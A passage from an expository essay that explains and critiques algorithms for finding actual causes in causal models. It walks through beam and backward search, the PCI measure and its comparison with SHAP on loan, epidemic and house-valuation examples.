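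A program can recognize both shapes in linear time. The method also works for a wider class of models that divide into a chain of smaller graphs, but finding such a division is NP-complete in general. These results do not help with densely connected models.

### Approximate search

Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, accept that a program may miss some causes in exchange for speed. They use the 2015 test, which is simpler to check because a single run of the model confirms AC2 once the program has the right variables to hold fixed and the right alternative values. Earlier tools, which used general-purpose solvers, could handle only true-or-false variables and required all the equations.

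The basic method is a beam search. In the case of Suzy, Billy and the bottle, the program first changes one variable at a time, but no single change saves the bottle. The program keeps a fixed number of the most promising changes and extends each by one variable, which it either changes as well or holds at its actual value. Stopping Suzy's throw while holding Billy's miss fixed saves the bottle, so the program lists her throw as a cause. Stopping both throws also saves it, but the program discards this pair because it contains a smaller cause, Suzy's throw.

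A second method works backwards through the causal graph from the outcome. It looks for ways to prevent the outcome by changing the variables that directly determine it, then replaces those variables with the ones that determine them, and so on. Reyd and colleagues proved that an exact version of this search finds all the actual causes and nothing else.

Reyd and colleagues tested both methods on a model of attackers trying to obtain a computer's master key. With ten attackers, the model has 113 variables, and the exact backward search found every cause in an average of 1.23 seconds. With five attackers and a beam of eight, the overlap between the causes found and the true causes was 90 points out of 100 lower for the beam search than for the backward search. Reyd and colleagues acknowledge that this model suits the backward search because it limits the number of ways to prevent the outcome.

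They also generated 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables. A beam search with a beam of eight and at most five steps found exactly the right causes in 63% of them. The exact backward search was always right when given the correct graph. Removing up to one true arrow into each variable reduced its accuracy to 40%. With one false arrow added into each variable, it was still always right but typically needed about 1.8 times as many runs of the model. It is therefore safer to include an arrow when unsure whether one variable affects another.

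Both methods need a simulator or some other way to predict the result of any intervention. The beam search also needs a measure of how close an intervention comes to preventing the outcome. Neither method handles continuous variables directly, which is a serious limitation for a model of house prices.

### From a search to an average

Urbaniak and colleagues measure how often a randomly drawn set of held variables works, rather than asking whether any set does. In the original bank, suppose each draw changes only Alice's sex and picks one of the eight sets with equal probability. She gets the loan in 6/8 = 0.75 of the draws. If each draw changes only her credit, she never gets it. A program can estimate these fractions from a sample of draws, without trying every set.

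Their measure is called probabilistic causal impact, or PCI. The analyst supplies a causal model, a list of candidate causes and a list of variables that the program may hold fixed. To score one candidate, the program repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw values for the exogenous variables.
2. Draw a set of candidates that includes the one we want to score, and a separate set of variables to hold fixed.
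3. Draw alternative values for the candidates in the set.
4. Run the model with these candidates at their actual values, then run it again with the alternative values. Use the same exogenous values and hold the same variables fixed both times.
5. Give the pair of results a score.

The program then averages the scores and multiplies the average by the probability that a draw includes the candidate at all.

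The first run keeps the candidates at their actual values to test sufficiency, so the outcome should still occur. The second run changes their values to test necessity, so the outcome should change. For a yes-or-no outcome, a pair of runs scores 1 if the outcome occurs in the first run but not in the second, and 0 otherwise. For a numerical outcome, the score can be the second result's distance from the actual outcome minus the first result's distance. For example, if the software values a house at 300,000, and the two runs give 310,000 with the actual values and 220,000 with the alternatives, the pair scores 80,000 − 10,000 = 70,000.

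The alternative values usually come from the model's own distribution, given the variables upstream, but the program excludes values too close to the actual one. The analyst sets the minimum difference, such as how many square metres apart two floor areas must be to count as different. For a normally distributed variable whose actual value is its mean, excluding everything within 0.2 standard deviations removes about 16% of the distribution, and excluding everything within 0.8 removes about 58%.

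### Alice's score

Urbaniak and colleagues apply PCI to the version of Alice's bank that involves chance. The candidates are her sex and her credit. Each draw is equally likely to change her sex, her credit or both, and it holds the failed check fixed half the time. The first run always ends in refusal, so only the second run affects the score. The table gives the probability that she gets the loan in the second run.

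| Change | Failed check recalculated | Failed check held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| sex | 0.045 | 0.71 |
| credit | 0.18 | 0 |
| sex and credit | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The figure 0.71 comes from two cases. In 20% of draws, the bank checks Alice even as a woman, so the program holds the check at "failed", and a man with a failed check gets the loan 5% of the time. In another 70%, the bank would check her only if she were a man, so the program holds the check at "not failed", and a man then always gets the loan. The total is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.7 = 0.71.

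Each of the six cells has a probability of 1/6. The score for sex uses the first and last rows: (0.045 + 0.71 + 0.90 + 0.71)/6 = 0.394. The score for credit is (0.18 + 0 + 0.90 + 0.71)/6 = 0.298. Urbaniak and colleagues report 0.263 and 0.199, which are two-thirds of these figures, because their calculation multiplies twice by the 2/3 probability of including a candidate, while their definition does so only once. The ranking is the same either way.

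Sex ranks first because the failed check is held fixed. If the program always recalculated the check, only the first column would count. Sex would then score (0.045 + 0.90)/3 = 0.315 and credit would score (0.18 + 0.90)/3 = 0.36, which would wrongly rank credit above sex, as SHAP does.

About 90% of credit's score comes from draws that change both her sex and her credit. Such draws would also give credit a positive score at the original bank, which never considered credit. A positive score for a single variable therefore doesn't show that it is a cause.

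### When a positive score means a cause

Urbaniak and colleagues did prove a link with actual causes, but it concerns sets of variables in a known context. For each set of candidates, they calculate a score from the draws that change exactly that set. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The program can draw any set of candidates together with any set of held variables that does not overlap with it.
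- The variables it may hold fixed include those needed to reveal the cause.
- It can draw every combination of alternative values.
- No candidate is an exact function of the other candidates.

For continuous variables, the equations downstream of the candidates must also be continuous, and some alternative must move the outcome past the relevant threshold, not just onto it.

Under these conditions, the score of a set is positive exactly when the set meets AC1 and AC2 of the 2015 test. To satisfy AC3 as well, we discard every set that has a smaller subset with a positive score. The remaining sets with positive scores are exactly the actual causes among the candidates. At the original bank, sex alone and sex together with credit both have positive scores, but credit alone scores 0. We discard the pair, which leaves her sex as the only cause.

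Choosing the set with the highest score can pick the wrong cause. In the either-match fire, suppose we know that the forest burned but not who dropped a match. If the program draws small sets more often than large ones, as it should to favour minimal causes, a single match scores higher than the pair, even when both arsonists dropped matches and the pair is the actual cause.

The theorem applies to exact scores, but a program only estimates them. If just one of 2²⁰ equally likely sets reveals a cause, 10,000 draws have about a 1% chance of including it, so the program will almost always estimate a score of 0 for a cause whose exact score is positive. Urbaniak and colleagues accept that, in the worst case, finding a rare dependence by sampling can take as much computation as trying every set.

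### Patterns, rocks and an epidemic

Urbaniak and colleagues first tested PCI on an artificial model with known answers. It contains four causal patterns:

- a cause that is both necessary and sufficient;
- two causes that are each enough, like the matches in the either-match fire;
- a cause that another one forestalls, like Billy's throw;
- a variable that makes no difference.

They wrote ten checks, such as whether the active cause scores higher than the one it forestalls, and applied them to two cases. PCI passed all ten. Passing only required a difference larger than sampling error would produce, so the result supports the rankings more than the exact scores.

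The second test measured speed on increasingly large versions of the rock-throwing example, with 60 minutes of computing time for each size. Trying every set became too slow at about 17 variables. A version of PCI that scores only necessity remained fast enough up to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables. It identified causes correctly more than 85% of the time, up to about 60 variables according to one part of the paper and up to 89 according to another.

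The example favours sampling. If holding a set of variables fixed reveals a cause in this model, holding any larger set fixed does too, so many draws succeed. Trying every set is also a weak baseline. Reyd and colleagues' exact backward search handled 113 variables in about a second, although it ran on a different model and used that model's causal graph. The speed test shows that PCI can still work when brute force becomes impractical, but not that it is the fastest way to find actual causes.

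PCI has a clearer advantage over SHAP when variables are numerical and chance is involved. In one example, X affects M and M affects Y, with random noise at each step. When all three variables are 1, above their average of 0.5, SHAP gives X and M the same score, 0.25, for their effect on Y. PCI gives M 0.283 and X 0.249. If the program is also allowed to hold the third variable fixed, M's score rises to 0.319 and X's falls to 0.186. Urbaniak and colleagues wanted the direct cause to score higher, but they call this a convention and accept that a method could equally favour the more distant cause.

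When all three variables are at their average, SHAP gives both causes a score of 0, because there is no difference from the average to divide between them. PCI still gives both causes positive scores, so the owner of a house with average features and an average valuation could get an answer from PCI but not from SHAP.

The third test used a simulated epidemic in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. The two policies were lockdown and masks, and the outcome was whether the epidemic overshot a set threshold. The but-for test could not separate the policies, but PCI gave lockdown about twice the score of masks. Across 20 simulated epidemics, lockdown scored higher in 18, with an average gap of 0.701 and a standard error of 0.111. The ranking is therefore fairly stable within the model, but it is evidence about lockdowns in a real epidemic only if the model's equations are right.

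Urbaniak and colleagues also compared PCI with a method that scores variables by the slope of the model's equations. In an example about credit limits, whether that method ranked a customer's age above the time of their application depended on whether time was measured in hours or minutes.

### Valuing houses

The largest test used an automated valuation model, software that estimates house prices. A company already uses this model, which has machine-learned components trained on millions of records. PCI spread its scores for the internal variables across the model's upstream causal structure, while SHAP gave nearly all the weight to a few downstream variables close to the final valuation.

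This is good evidence that PCI can run on a commercial system, which exhaustive search could not. We can't tell from it whether the scores are correct, because nobody knows the true causes of these valuations. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that PCI and SHAP disagree here in the same direction as in their artificial tests. I don't find that very reassuring, because PCI doesn't always give more weight than SHAP to upstream causes. In the example with X and M, SHAP scored the two causes equally, while PCI gave a higher score to the one closer to the outcome. A confidentiality agreement also prevents the researchers from naming the variables, so a reader who knows about housing cannot judge whether the scores make sense.

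The theorem may not help either, because it excludes candidates that are exact functions of other candidates. Valuation software often calculates some internal quantities directly from others, and an analyst would have to leave those calculated quantities out of the list of candidates or do without the guarantee.

PCI also requires a trained causal model, and ordinary price data may not be enough to determine one. Houses with new kitchens might sell for more because buyers want new kitchens, or because owners on expensive streets renovate more often. Models based on these two assumptions might predict prices equally well but give different estimates of how much a new kitchen would add. PCI can average its scores over several models that fit the data, but averaging does not show which model is right. Even with an accurate account of how the software reached its valuation, an owner would not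 know whether to renovate.

Besides the model, the analyst chooses the candidates, the variables the program may hold fixed, both distributions and the scoring rule, and these choices also affect the results. For Alice, removing one variable from the list of those the program may hold fixed reversed the ranking. If the program draws some candidates more often than others, their scores are also hard to compare unless the analyst corrects for this. Urbaniak and colleagues present these as choices made openly that other methods leave unstated. That is fair, but a company explaining its own valuations could try several settings and publish the one it likes best.

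So far, the evidence on PCI comes from its designers, who also wrote the standards it had to meet. An independent test on a real system would require a published causal model of that system and known actual causes, and Reyd and colleagues know of no system with both.
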